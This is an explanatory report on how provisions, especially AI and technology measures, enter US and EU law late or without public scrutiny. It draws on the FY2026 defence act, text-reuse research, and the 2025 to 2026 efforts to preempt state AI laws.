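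The table matches provisions by subject, not wording, so it dates the ideas. Anyone who wants to cite a row as settled should first compare the texts and check the negotiators' own statement. The House dates are the latest possible, since some of the language may already have been in the drafts of 11 July. The draft to check is the print for the cyber subcommittee, in the House Armed Services Committee's *Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery and National Defense Authorization Act*.

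GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), a list written for government contractors, gives a much higher share. It labels six of 20 provisions, or 30%, as "new", meaning that neither chamber's draft had them. At least two of the labels look wrong, because K&L Gates had found provisions on biological data for AI (now section 245) and cybersecurity training (now section 1515) in the House bill months earlier. Both had since changed number, and the first had also moved to a different part of the act. Removing those two labels lowers the share to four of 20, or 20%.

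The other four labels are doubtful for a different reason. Those provisions are in the act's intelligence division, which began as a separate authorization bill with its own committees and reports. Comparing them with the two defence bills cannot show that they were new, so a researcher would have to search the intelligence bills as well.

The sample of eight probably makes the act look better than it was. Military AI is the armed services committees' own subject, and their staff had most of a year to work on it. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House committee, told the House that the bill also had material from other committees "riding along with it". Late additions seem more likely in that material, which the sample leaves out. That material includes the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which restricts American investment in Chinese AI and other technologies. A short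 title like this inside a larger act is a good clue that the text began as a separate bill, so it is a sensible search term.

Some text starts outside Congress. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary*, the act put 30 of the Trump administration's legislative proposals into law. The earliest version of those provisions may be in a document that an agency sent to Congress.

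### Early, but examined by whom?

Seven of the eight sections count as early in the everyday sense that their subjects were public months before the end. There is much less evidence that anyone examined them.

The Senate committee marked up its bill in closed session, so outsiders could not read the text until 15 July, after the committee had finished with it. The House subcommittees held no markups that year. The House drafts came out on a Friday, and the full committee took them up the following Tuesday. Outside experts had 146 days to read the Senate text before the negotiators released their agreement, but no witnesses testify at the floor stage. Anyone could write to a member of Congress, though a private letter leaves no public record.

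Under a strict definition, the four sections that came only from the Senate could therefore count as late from the start, because no open committee stage on that bill followed their publication. That definition raises the share of late provisions from between zero and one in eight to at least half. Anyone who publishes such a share should say which definition of "late" they used.

The committee reports (S.Rept. 119-39 and H.Rept. 119-231) and the hearings that preceded them are the places to look for evidence that a section was examined. Entries in defence committee reports are often a single paragraph restating what a section would do. Such an entry shows that the committee knew about the section, but it is weak evidence that anyone scrutinised it. Unless a report or hearing transcript discusses the substance of the section, it belongs under "early but unexamined".

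It makes sense to begin with the provisions that affect the most people. Most of the eight sections give instructions only to the Defense Department, but two also affect contractors. Kraus notes that the security standards in section 1513 will become requirements in procurement contracts, and WilmerHale reads section 1532 as stopping contractors from using the banned AI tools.

Published summaries disagree about section 1532. The Congressional Research Service and WilmerHale both describe a ban that covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Kraus describes a narrower ban on models from DeepSeek and companies linked to its funder, plus an instruction that the secretary of defence consider guidance to restrict other companies from adversary nations. The section's heading, which begins "Guidance and Prohibition", fits his reading better. The difference matters a great deal to a company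 selling software built on a Chinese model outside the narrower ban, and only the enacted text can settle which reading is right.

### Joint explanatory statements as evidence

A joint explanatory statement is the negotiators' account of the text they agreed, and it normally accompanies a conference report. The 2026 defence act had no conference, but its negotiators issued a statement with the same legal effect. The statement is in the Congressional Record for 10 December 2025, and the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026* (2026) reprints it with the text of the law.

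The explanatory statement is usually the best single document for dating a provision. An entry in a defence act's statement typically shows the provision's section number in the House or Senate bill, whether the other bill had a similar provision and what the negotiators changed. If neither bill had the provision, that is strong evidence that it was added at the end, though it may have come from a separate bill. The statement also covers provisions that the negotiators decided not to adopt.

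The statement has weaknesses as evidence. The people who made the deal wrote it, and they have little reason to draw attention to an awkward change. An entry may describe an amendment as "clarifying" when it has narrowed a duty, so the two wordings still need comparing. More importantly, the statement can show where a clause came from, such as the Senate bill, without showing that anyone outside the committee had ever looked at it.

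Some statements are less informative. The one for the act's intelligence division, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, does not list the chamber of origin for each section. It refers readers to the two intelligence committees' reports and to a classified annex, which describes the committees' actions in detail. Some provisions may therefore have a careful written explanation that the public cannot see.

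The annex is one reason to treat "unexamined" as a statement about the public record. A researcher should also check the exact date of the House committee's intelligence report, H.Rept. 119-389, before counting it as early scrutiny. The House numbers its reports in sequence, and the Rules Committee's report on floor amendments to the defence bill, H.Rept. 119-255, came out on 9 September, so the intelligence report must be later than that.

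A statement can also add substance. Section 6602 of the act requires each intelligence agency to evaluate the AI it buys or builds, but WilmerHale found little in the section on how to do so. The committees filled part of this gap in their statement, where they wrote that an agency should at least document where a system's data came from, keep testing the system in real conditions, set terms for retraining or retiring it, and monitor it after purchase. These ideas are sensible and may well influence what agencies do, but someone checking only the text of the act would miss them. The Congressional Record printed the statement on 12 December, two days after the House had voted.

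### Mistakes to watch for

It is easy to date a provision by its subject and miss later changes to its wording. The steering committee in section 1535, for example, was in both chambers' bills, so the idea is early. The committee's tasks include studying artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Kraus points out that the act does not define the term. An earlier version defined it as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The definition was removed later, and dating that change means finding the last version that included it.

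The damage is small in this case because the committee only studies and reports, and its members can decide for themselves what AGI covers. If the same thing happened in a law that regulated AGI developers, nobody could be sure which companies had to comply.

A related mistake is to credit a provision with scrutiny that an earlier wording received. Suppose a security researcher testifies that 15 days is a reasonable deadline for reporting an AI incident, and the final text says 72 hours. Her testimony supports the duty to report but not the deadline. Similarly, outside analysis of the committee bills, such as K&L Gates' summary, could not have covered the AI provisions that the House later added on the floor. Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025) lists two of them: an annual report on the Defense Department's use of AI in its business practices, from Jim Himes, and an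 analysis of tools against hostile AI, from Zach Nunn.

Deletions are harder to find because the final act contains no words to search for. The only way to catch them is to check whether each provision in the House and Senate bills survived into the act. GovWin lists as dropped a House requirement for between two and 12 projects using generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and a Senate provision to speed up an AI system for spotting missile threats.

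The GAIN AI Act was a larger deletion. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. WilmerHale found it in an earlier version of the defence bill and notes reports of strong opposition from the White House. A count of late additions would miss this deletion, although for a chipmaker it may have been the most valuable change in the negotiation. The count would also miss the failed attempt to add preemption of state AI laws, which left nothing in the final text.

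Politicians' statements can help identify what was removed from a bill. In the final House debate, Adam Smith, the leading Democrat on the armed services committee, said of things Republicans had wanted in the bill, "We got those out". *FY26 NDAA Highlights*, a summary by the committee's Democrats, describes some of them. Party summaries are selective, but they are a quick way to find deletions worth checking.

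A provision with no public record of scrutiny may still have received plenty through private consultation. ARI says it helped shape both chambers' versions of the steering committee, advocated for the security standards in section 1513 and helped the assessment framework in section 1533 survive the final talks.

Still, an advocacy group has an interest in claiming credit, and nobody who wasn't present can tell what it advised or who argued against it. Such claims belong in the notes, attributed to whoever made them. They should not change a provision's status from unexamined to examined until somebody produces a document others can read, such as a memo or a letter to the committee.

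## How often provisions arrive after review

Nobody appears to have counted how many provisions become law both late and unexamined. A count would require finding out when each provision in a large set of laws was added, then searching the hearings and reports for it. Political scientists have counted several related things, mostly with text-reuse software, which finds passages that two documents share. Their figures range from about 4% to about half, mostly because they counted different things.

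### Matching a law to earlier bills

The provisions of the 2010 health care law are hard to trace. The law began as H.R. 3590, a six-page bill on mortgage help for members of the armed forces. The Senate replaced its contents with 906 pages on health care, and the House accepted the new text without changes. Because the bill itself had almost no useful history, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) looked for the provisions' origins in other bills in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*.

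They collected the published versions of every bill from the 111th Congress (2009–10), 28,891 texts, and split them into 119,704 distinct sections. Comparing every pair of sections would have taken 7.2 billion comparisons, so they first applied a quick filter that kept only pairs sharing at least five ten-word sequences, not counting very common ones. About 1.6 million pairs passed.

For each of these pairs, a program took a shared ten-word run as its seed and extended the match outwards, one character at a time. The method, known as local alignment, comes from genetics, where researchers use it to find similar stretches in two sequences. The program kept a running score:

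- 2 points for each character that matches
- minus 1 for each character that differs
- minus 5 for starting a gap, where one text has words that the other lacks
- minus 0.5 for each character in the gap

The match stops when the two sections differ too much. Only the shared stretch counts, so two sections can match even if they have little else in common. Wilkerson and colleagues took a score above 1,046 as a sign that two sections shared a "policy idea", meaning a grant of legal authority such as a new duty on employers. An unbroken match needs 524 characters, or roughly 85 words, to score that high.

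Small edits barely lower the score, which helps in tracing an idea but makes the score a risky way to judge whether anyone examined that idea. If a later bill copied a 750-character section but changed its compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, one character would differ and the score would fall from 1,500 to 1,497. The program would correctly report that the two bills share an idea, although the edit could bring many more models under the law.

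To test the method, two of the researchers and an assistant labelled 3,400 matches by hand. They agreed more than 90% of the time on whether a match contained a shared policy idea, and about 16% of the matches did. The largest group was boilerplate, such as clauses that set up a commission or require a report. The researchers trained a second program to discard boilerplate, then checked how well the score picked out shared ideas among the remaining matches. The method found 97.3% of the shared ideas in this test (its recall), and 65% of the matches it reported contained one (its precision).

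The recall figure is probably too high, because the test used only pairs that the software had already matched and so left out ideas that someone had completely reworded. Most of the false matches were boilerplate, and the researchers labelled another 2,000 matches to improve the boilerplate filter before they produced their main results, so the precision figure probably understates the precision of those results.

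Of the health care law's 432 substantive sections, 312 (72%) matched sections of 204 earlier bills. Only four of those bills became law on their own. Wilkerson and colleagues counted 1,207 shared ideas, an average of nearly four per matched section, so a section would often still count as matched if one of its matches were false. They also found that 124 sections matched bills published before the first of the main committee bills.

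Some of the other 120 sections, which make up 28% of the law, may have been new. But a section could also go unmatched because a drafter had reworded it or because it was too short to reach 1,046 points. The comparison also covered only bills from the same Congress. The requirement that individuals buy health insurance first appeared in Congress in Republican bills in 1993, and Massachusetts enacted one in 2006. A section based only on texts like these would count as unmatched, however many experts had studied them. A section would also count as unmatched if witnesses had discussed the idea at a hearing but no earlier bill had included it.

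A match also doesn't prove that anyone examined the provision. Two of the matched provisions had very different histories. There is plenty of public evidence that people had examined the substance of the law's rules on nursing home transparency. The rules matched a bill from Senator Charles Grassley, who had worked on the subject since he chaired the Senate's Special Committee on Aging in the late 1990s. In 2007 the committee's new chair called him as the first witness at a hearing on it.

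The second provision, which gives nursing mothers break time at work, matched a Senate bill from June 2009 that never got out of committee. That bill would have required employers to make "reasonable efforts" to provide a private place other than a bathroom. The enacted text required them to provide the place, which is a stricter duty. The software rightly treated the two texts as the same idea, but a researcher who relied on the match alone would have missed this change.

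Official records would have been a poor substitute for the software. None of the earlier bills just described was on the Congressional Research Service's list of bills related to the health care law, and five of the 13 bills on the list had contributed nothing to the law. A match does not prove that the drafters copied from the earlier bill, since both might have had a common source. That matters for giving a legislator credit, but not for dating a provision, because it is enough to know that the text was public.

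### Bills that pass inside other bills

A second set of studies follows whole bills. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) examines "hitchhiker" bills, which become law as part of another bill. Their summary for a general audience, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* (LegBranch), covers two decades of lawmaking and reports that about half of all bills that become law do so as hitchhikers. If a typical Congress passes about 300 bills under their own names, it also enacts roughly 300 hitchhikers.

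Hitchhiking is especially common for bills that start in the Senate, more of which become law inside House bills than on their own. One reason is that the Constitution requires bills raising revenue to begin in the House, so a senator with a revenue proposal has to attach it to a House bill.

Krutz found that 16% of serious bills ended up in an omnibus bill, but his total included bills that failed, and he looked only at omnibus packages. Casas and colleagues arrived at their higher figure of one half by starting from the bills that succeeded and counting any bill that carried another. Their figure probably understates hitchhiking, because it leaves out bills that passed only in part or in a later Congress.

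One half would be a badly misleading measure of late provisions, though, because a bill can join another one in committee, months before the final vote and after a hearing of its own. The count also leaves out the most worrying provisions. Every hitchhiker was a published bill before it was added to another, so the count cannot include a clause that somebody wrote on the last night of negotiations and never introduced.

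Reynolds and Hanson came closer to counting such clauses in their study of omnibus spending bills. They compared each package with other bills from the same Congress, using plagiarism software that looked for runs of six identical words. They checked a bill by hand if at least 20% of its words appeared in the package, or 15% if the overlap was at least 75 words. Using this search and official lists, they linked 235 non-spending additions to 374 bills. The typical addition had two earlier counterparts, but about 14 of the 235 (6%) had none.

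That 6% is probably the best available estimate of how much of this material was new, but it leaves out policy riders, where new text seems more likely. It also measures only whether a provision had been introduced before, and one member of Congress can introduce a bill without any scrutiny. Most earlier versions had not got far through hearings, markups and committee reports, so a provision in one of these packages had very likely been public before but was much less likely to have been through a committee in public.

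The interviews in the same study suggest that leaders screen out many last-minute requests. One Senate leadership aide said that anyone who brought a proposal the day before was too late, but that someone who had spent months building support in both parties had a chance. Sponsors who had first tried the ordinary process also did better, because leaders took it as a sign of good faith. These accounts fit the small number of additions with no earlier counterpart.

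Many of the members who use these methods have little control over the timetable. In *Crediting Invisible Work*, Eatough and Preece (2024) traced reused text to credit House members for wording that passed in other members' bills, and found that women were more likely than men to make law this way. Representative Sheila Jackson Lee sponsored 41 bills in the 110th Congress (2007–08), and none became law, but wording from her bills was included in two laws sponsored by other members. A rule that made it harder to attach provisions to other bills would especially affect members like her, who cannot easily get a vote on their own bills.

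### Words that first appear in a trilogue

In the European Union, the closed stage (the trilogues) comes at a more predictable point, so researchers can study how much of a law first appears there. Most legislation goes through this stage. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), reports that 89% of proposals in the 2014–2019 term and 86% in the next were agreed at first reading, usually after trilogues.

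Laloux and Delreux (2021), in *The origins of EU legislation*, traced the wording of 219 EU acts adopted between 2012 and 2018 to its sources. They concluded that most of the text came from the Commission's proposals and that trilogues added only a limited amount. Their earlier conference paper, *Agenda-setting, concession-trading or problem-solving?*, sets out the method step by step.

First they removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", and reduced the rest to their roots, so that "conformed" and "conformation" counted as one word. Then they crossed out every word in the final act that was already in the Commission's proposal or in the positions that the Parliament and the Council had adopted before the trilogues. The remaining words must have been added during the trilogues.

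The conference paper applied this to a larger set of 278 acts and gave the following averages. They are the best guide to the size of the trilogue share, but their sample is not exactly the same as the published article's.

| Where the word first appeared | Average share of the final act |
|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 63% |
| Positions of both the Parliament and the Council | 24% |
| Parliament's position only | 6% |
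| Council's position only | 3% |
| Trilogue | 4% |

Four per cent is far less than a law written from scratch overnight, but in an act with 50,000 counted words it comes to 2,000 words. That is enough for several articles and far more than anyone needs to change a threshold.

The method can also miss new rules, so the 4% is a better measure of new vocabulary than of new law. If negotiators add a sentence exempting small providers, it may add nothing to the trilogue share if all its words already appear in the Commission's proposal. A deletion adds nothing either. Even "not" may go uncounted, since standard lists of very common words often include it.

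The average also hides wide differences between subjects. In the conference paper, the trilogue share was 0.2% for acts handled by the Parliament's regional development committee and 9% for those handled by its employment committee. Directives, which each member state has to write into national law, had a higher trilogue share than other acts. The published article adds that the Commission's share fell when the institutions disagreed strongly, so the average probably understates how much a contested proposal changes.

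An approaching European election had no clear effect on whose wording ended up in the final acts. But as a country neared the end of its six-month Council presidency, final acts contained less of the Commission's wording and more of what the Parliament and the Council had proposed. Laloux and Delreux had expected this deadline to have the opposite effect, reasoning that hurried negotiators would fall back on the original text. They suggest that presidencies try to close as many files as possible before their term ends, including the difficult ones. All the acts predate the negotiation of the AI Act.

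### Whether closed talks change laws more

Cross and Hermansson (2017), in *Legislative amendments and informal politics in the European Union*, measured the total change to each Commission proposal as the smallest number of edits needed to turn it into the final law. They found that proposals changed more when the institutions negotiated informally, but a 2018 study by Kreppel found no robust effect.

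*The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations* (Laloux, 2024) offers a convincing explanation for the conflict. Some proposals are so uncontroversial that the Parliament and the Council pass them at first reading without negotiation. Earlier researchers had grouped these "trivial agreements" with laws that went through the full formal procedure. Since trivial agreements hardly change, they lowered the group's average amount of change and made trilogue laws look heavily amended by comparison.

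Grouping trivial agreements with laws agreed formally at second reading reverses the apparent effect of informal negotiation. Laloux studied 1,192 laws from 1999 to 2016, using a measure that is roughly the probability that any one word of the proposal changes. Laws negotiated informally scored 4 percentage points lower than those agreed formally at second reading, and trivial agreements scored 28 points lower. The second-reading laws and the trivial agreements were about equally common, at 18% and 19% of the sample, so their combined average is about 14 points below that of the second-reading laws alone. Informal laws therefore seem to change about 10 points more than the combined group, even though they change 4 points less than the second-reading laws. When Laloux reran the analysis with the old grouping, he got a difference of 12 points.

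Pierce (2023), in *Trilogues in EU Legislation*, reached a similar result with different software. He found that laws negotiated in trilogues changed no more or less than others, although their ideological position moved less. More complex laws changed more.

These results weaken the claim that trilogues lead to heavier rewriting. They are much less useful for judging scrutiny. All of these researchers compared the first text with the last, so they counted an amendment that a parliamentary committee debated in public the same as one that three negotiators agreed late at night.

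A Swiss study has the same limit but helps explain why legislators change some bills more than others. *Legislating or rubber-stamping?* (Gava, Jaquet and Sciarini, 2020) compared about 1,700 bills from 1995 to 2015 before and after they went through parliament. Parliament amended bills a fair amount, though the extent varied widely. It changed bills more when they were subject to direct democracy, ranked high on the parliamentary agenda or attracted media attention. The study did not confirm any effect of election timing.

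An obscure technical bill may leave parliament much as the government wrote it, perhaps because nobody looked closely, or because the government had guessed what members would accept and drafted the bill to match. Gava and colleagues tried to allow for the second possibility, which the text alone can't rule out.

Newer software may catch some of the changes that older programs miss. Rodilla Lázaro and Casas's *Large Language Models for Text Reuse* uses language models to follow about 93,000 amendments introduced in the Spanish parliament between 1996 and 2019. One of its examples is an amendment that says only something like "delete article 12". Older programs cannot trace it because it contains none of the words it would remove, but a language model can look up the article and check whether it survived. The researchers also coded more than 5,000 amendments by hand to test the model's answers.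 The same approach could in principle flag a changed digit or a missing "not", which matter more in AI bills than long passages of shared text.

### Four American technology measures

None of these studies reports a separate figure for technology law, and there seems to be no published count for it. The tally of eight AI sections in the fiscal 2026 defence act comes from a single statute. To estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points either way, a researcher would need to date a random sample of roughly 100 technology provisions and check each against the public record, which one person could do in a few months.

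Until someone measures how often provisions arrive after review, the only evidence is a set of well-known cases. These can't be used to estimate a rate, because people remember them partly for their unusual procedure, while technology provisions that have hearings and pass in the normal way get little coverage. But the cases do show the different ways a measure can miss review.

| Measure | First text in Congress | Became law as part of | Hearings |
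|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Decency Act | February 1995 | Telecommunications Act, February 1996 | None before the Senate voted; one day on the subject afterwards |
| Cybersecurity Act of 2015 | Separate House and Senate bills, spring 2015 | Omnibus spending act, December 2015 | Several on sharing information about threats; none on the merged text |
| CLOUD Act | February 2018 | Omnibus spending act, March 2018 | Two on the problem in 2017; none on the bill |
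| TikTok law | March 2024 | Foreign aid package, April 2024 | One in the House, two days after introduction; none in the Senate |

Senator James Exon proposed the Communications Decency Act to keep indecent material on the internet away from children. A Senate committee put a version into its telecommunications bill after finishing its hearings, and the full Senate adopted a revised version by 84 to 16 in June 1995. The Judiciary Committee held a hearing on online pornography the following month, and Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the Senate had legislated first. In August the House added an amendment from Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden that shields websites from liability for most of what their users post, and the final act contained both this amendment and a version of Exon's proposal.

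In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court noted the absence of hearings and struck down the act's main restrictions on indecent material. The Cox–Wyden amendment survived as Section 230, which protected American social media companies as they grew. Section 230 has many critics today, but it has lasted for three decades. Both parts skipped the usual review, so no one could have predicted from the procedure alone which one would fail in court.

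The Cybersecurity Act, which encourages companies to share information about attacks with the government, received much more early review. Committees held hearings on the subject in early 2015, the House passed two bills in April, and the Senate passed its own in October. Negotiators then merged the three bills without a conference committee and released the result inside a spending package on 16 December. Both chambers voted two days later. The final text let the president name an agency other than the Department of Homeland Security to receive companies' data directly, as long as it was not part of the Defense Department. Privacy groups objected to that power but had almost no time to contest it. The earlier hearings helped in assessing the general scheme but offered little information about this clause.

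The CLOUD Act was introduced on 6 February 2018 and became law 45 days later without a hearing or markup of its own. Committees in both chambers had held hearings in 2017 on the underlying problem of access to data held abroad, after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland in response to an American warrant. The act made clear that such warrants reach data overseas, and it allowed agreements under which foreign police could ask American companies for data directly. It passed as part of a spending package, which the House voted on the day after leaders released the text.

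The TikTok law is the hardest of the four to classify. It required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or lose access to American app stores. A House committee took evidence from officials in a closed session and approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, and the House passed it six days later. The session counts as a hearing, but outside experts had only two days to read the bill beforehand and could not hear what the officials said.

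The bill then stalled in the Senate, so House leaders put a revised version into a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The revision gave ByteDance 270 days to sell, up from 180, and let the president add another 90. This late change to a consequential provision probably made the law more workable. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee responsible for the bill, had asked for a longer deadline and supported the new version. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

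Three of the four measures reached the final vote in bills that most members felt they had to pass. Two of those bills funded the government, and the third sent aid to allies at war. The Telecommunications Act was less urgent, but it had taken years to negotiate, and few members were willing to lose it over a title on indecency.

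## Adding AI rules to bills that Congress must pass

Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, each time through a bill that most of their members felt they could not let fail. They began in May with a clause in a budget bill, but the Senate removed the clause on 1 July. In November, Republican leaders looked for a way to add one to the annual defence bill. The operative clause in the budget bill was only a few lines long, so its changes are easy to follow. One member who had voted for the bill later said publicly that she had not known the clause was there.

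### How the moratorium entered the budget bill

The budget bill used reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate by simple majority if its provisions concern the budget. It extended 2017 tax cuts that were about to expire, so its failure would have raised taxes for most households. Republicans had narrow majorities in both chambers and strong reasons to pass it whatever else it contained.

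The House Energy and Commerce Committee published its part of the bill late on Sunday 11 May. One section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems with AI. The same section included a ten-year moratorium that barred states from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The committee began its markup two days later and approved the text by 30 votes to 24 on 14 May, after a session of about 26 hours.

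The third item on that list covered much more than what most people call AI. The bill defined an automated decision system as any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. A landlord who ranks applicants with a simple statistical formula would be using one. States could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like any other technology, such as a law against fraud, but not a law specifically about tenant scores.

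The idea had received some scrutiny before May. In 2024, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, proposed a "learning period" without state AI rules. A bipartisan House task force discussed preemption in its report that December and recommended a study of existing federal and state laws. At a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, Ted Cruz asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether he would support a ten-year learning period. Altman replied that he wasn't sure what that meant, but that he liked the idea of a single light-touch federal approach.

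The text came out three days after Altman spoke, so none of this was scrutiny of it. A House subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation on 21 May, a week after the full committee had approved the moratorium and one day before the House voted. The moratorium was in the first version that the committee published, but no witness discussed its wording before the markup. Outsiders had to object by letter, as 40 state attorneys general from both parties did on 16 May.

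The House passed the bill on the morning of 22 May by 215 to 214, with one member voting "present". Leaders had revised the moratorium shortly before the vote, and members had no chance to vote on it separately. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote that she had not known about the moratorium, which was on pages 278 and 279 of the bill, and would have voted no if she had. A week earlier Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, had told voters that he had not known about another part of the bill, which limited judges' power to enforce contempt orders.

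Greene's account is easy to believe, because the bill ran to more than 1,000 pages and the admission was embarrassing enough that she had little reason to invent it. Still, such statements are convenient once a clause has become unpopular, and when she voted, the moratorium had been public for 11 days and the attorneys general had already attacked it. Her vote was also unusually important, since the bill would have failed by one vote if she had voted no and no other votes had changed. In practice, leaders would probably have dropped the clause to keep her vote.

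### What the Byrd rule tests

The Senate could not simply accept the House's wording. Reconciliation bills can pass without the usual 60 votes, so the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, limits what they may contain. A provision breaks the rule if it has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or if its effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. For example, if a bill banned a type of chatbot and charged each offender a $1 fee, the revenue would be merely incidental to the ban. Four other tests concern committee jurisdiction, missed budget targets, deficits in later years and Social Security.

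Any senator can enforce the rule by raising a point of order, a formal objection that a provision breaks the chamber's rules. The presiding officer decides, normally on the parliamentarian's advice, and it takes 60 votes to waive the rule. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Most disputes end earlier, in closed meetings known as the "Byrd bath", where staff from both parties argue their case to the parliamentarian.

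A flat ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises federal money, so the House version would very probably have failed. On 5 June, Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, published a version that tied the moratorium to a $42.45 billion federal programme for broadband in places without good internet access. States that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

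The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, accepted this approach around 21 June. Five days later Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat, said that MacDonough had asked Cruz to make clear that the condition covered only $500 million of new money. Cruz's office maintained that the condition covered only that money, but Cantwell and other opponents thought the revised text still put the older money at risk.

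If only the $500 million was at stake, an equal share for each of the 50 states would be $10 million, which a state like California could easily give up to keep its laws. If the full $42.45 billion was at stake, an equal share would be about $850 million, and the moratorium would be close to compulsory for any state with many unconnected homes.

MacDonough had to decide whether the provision was budgetary, and the Byrd rule gave her no reason to ask whether anyone had studied it. The rule reduced scrutiny of the provision, because Cruz had to replace wording that had been through a House markup. His new wording had not been through any, since Senate committees held no markups on their parts of the bill.

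### The compromise that lasted a day

Some Republicans disliked the moratorium because it would override laws their own states had passed. Marsha Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had a law protecting performers from AI copies of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted several kinds of law, including laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness.

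To qualify for an exemption, a law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A law that makes chatbot companies check users' ages, for example, costs those companies more than it costs anyone else, so a company could argue that the exemption didn't apply. Child-safety groups objected, and Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of 30 June.

| Version | State laws affected | Period | Consequence for states |
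|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, 11 May | Laws "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems | 10 years | No enforcement |
| House bill, 22 May | Laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" them, except where breaking the law is a crime | 10 years | No enforcement |
| Senate committee, 5 June | Much the same | 10 years | Loss of federal broadband money if they enforce |
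| Cruz–Blackburn, 29 June | Much the same, minus the conditional exemptions | 5 years | Loss of a share of $500 million in new broadband money, on Cruz's reading |

After the time for debate on a reconciliation bill runs out, senators can still demand votes on amendments, often through the night. An amendment that deletes a provision needs only a simple majority. At about 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Blackburn and Cantwell that removed the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50 later that day, and it became law on 4 July without the moratorium.

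The margin makes opposition to the clause look broader than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, so four Republican votes would be enough to delete it if every Democrat voted the same way. Blackburn and Susan Collins backed the amendment, and Josh Hawley had already promised to fight the moratorium. The clause was almost certain to be deleted, so its remaining supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it, and even Cruz voted to delete it.

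### The defence bill and the executive order

Within five months, Republicans were again promoting preemption language, as Quinlan (2025) reported on 19 November in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The defence bill was the obvious place for it because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and each chamber votes once on the final text, with no amendments.

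The attempt was public for about two weeks. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, though leaders were still looking at other places for it. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) described this as a defeat for a coalition of technology companies backed by the White House's AI chief. The text negotiators released less than a week after Scalise's remarks had many AI provisions, but none that preempted state AI laws.

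Adding preemption to the defence bill was harder than it looked. Reconciliation had needed only Republican votes, but the defence bill needed 60 senators and the consent of the leading Democrats on both armed services committees. Republicans were also still divided, and governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida publicly opposed preemption. Its backers never released an agreed text, which spared them an argument about wording but kept anyone undecided from checking which state laws would survive.

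President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December that asked his advisers to recommend a federal law preempting conflicting state AI laws (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The order also set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to withhold some remaining broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considered onerous. Withholding broadband money revived the method that 99 senators had voted to remove five months earlier.

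A president can direct federal agencies, but an executive order cannot cancel a state statute. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal move towards preemption since that month, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order doesn't seem to have deterred many legislators. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against.

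### A draft published for comment

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, instead published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two more members from each party supporting its release. They had not yet introduced it as a bill. Obernolte first wanted to hear from "stakeholders, experts, and the public", according to his office's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

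The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them, whereas the bipartisan draft offered federal duties in exchange. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers that build the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations.

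The preemption clause, section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), bars state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model and expires after three years. "Development" includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and testing before release. States keep their general laws and may regulate anything that happens after a model is deployed. If a hospital fine-tuned a model to read X-rays, for example, a state probably could not require it to test the model for errors before first use, but could require it to track errors afterwards.

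Trahan's office listed the state laws it expected the draft to displace. It called a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks "preempted", and the safety laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois "federalized". Roll Call pointed out that the draft doesn't make this distinction.

The draft was itself a large package that also covered AI fraud, job training and research security, and would have renewed the Cybersecurity Act of 2015. But anyone could read the AI clauses seven weeks before the sponsors introduced a bill.

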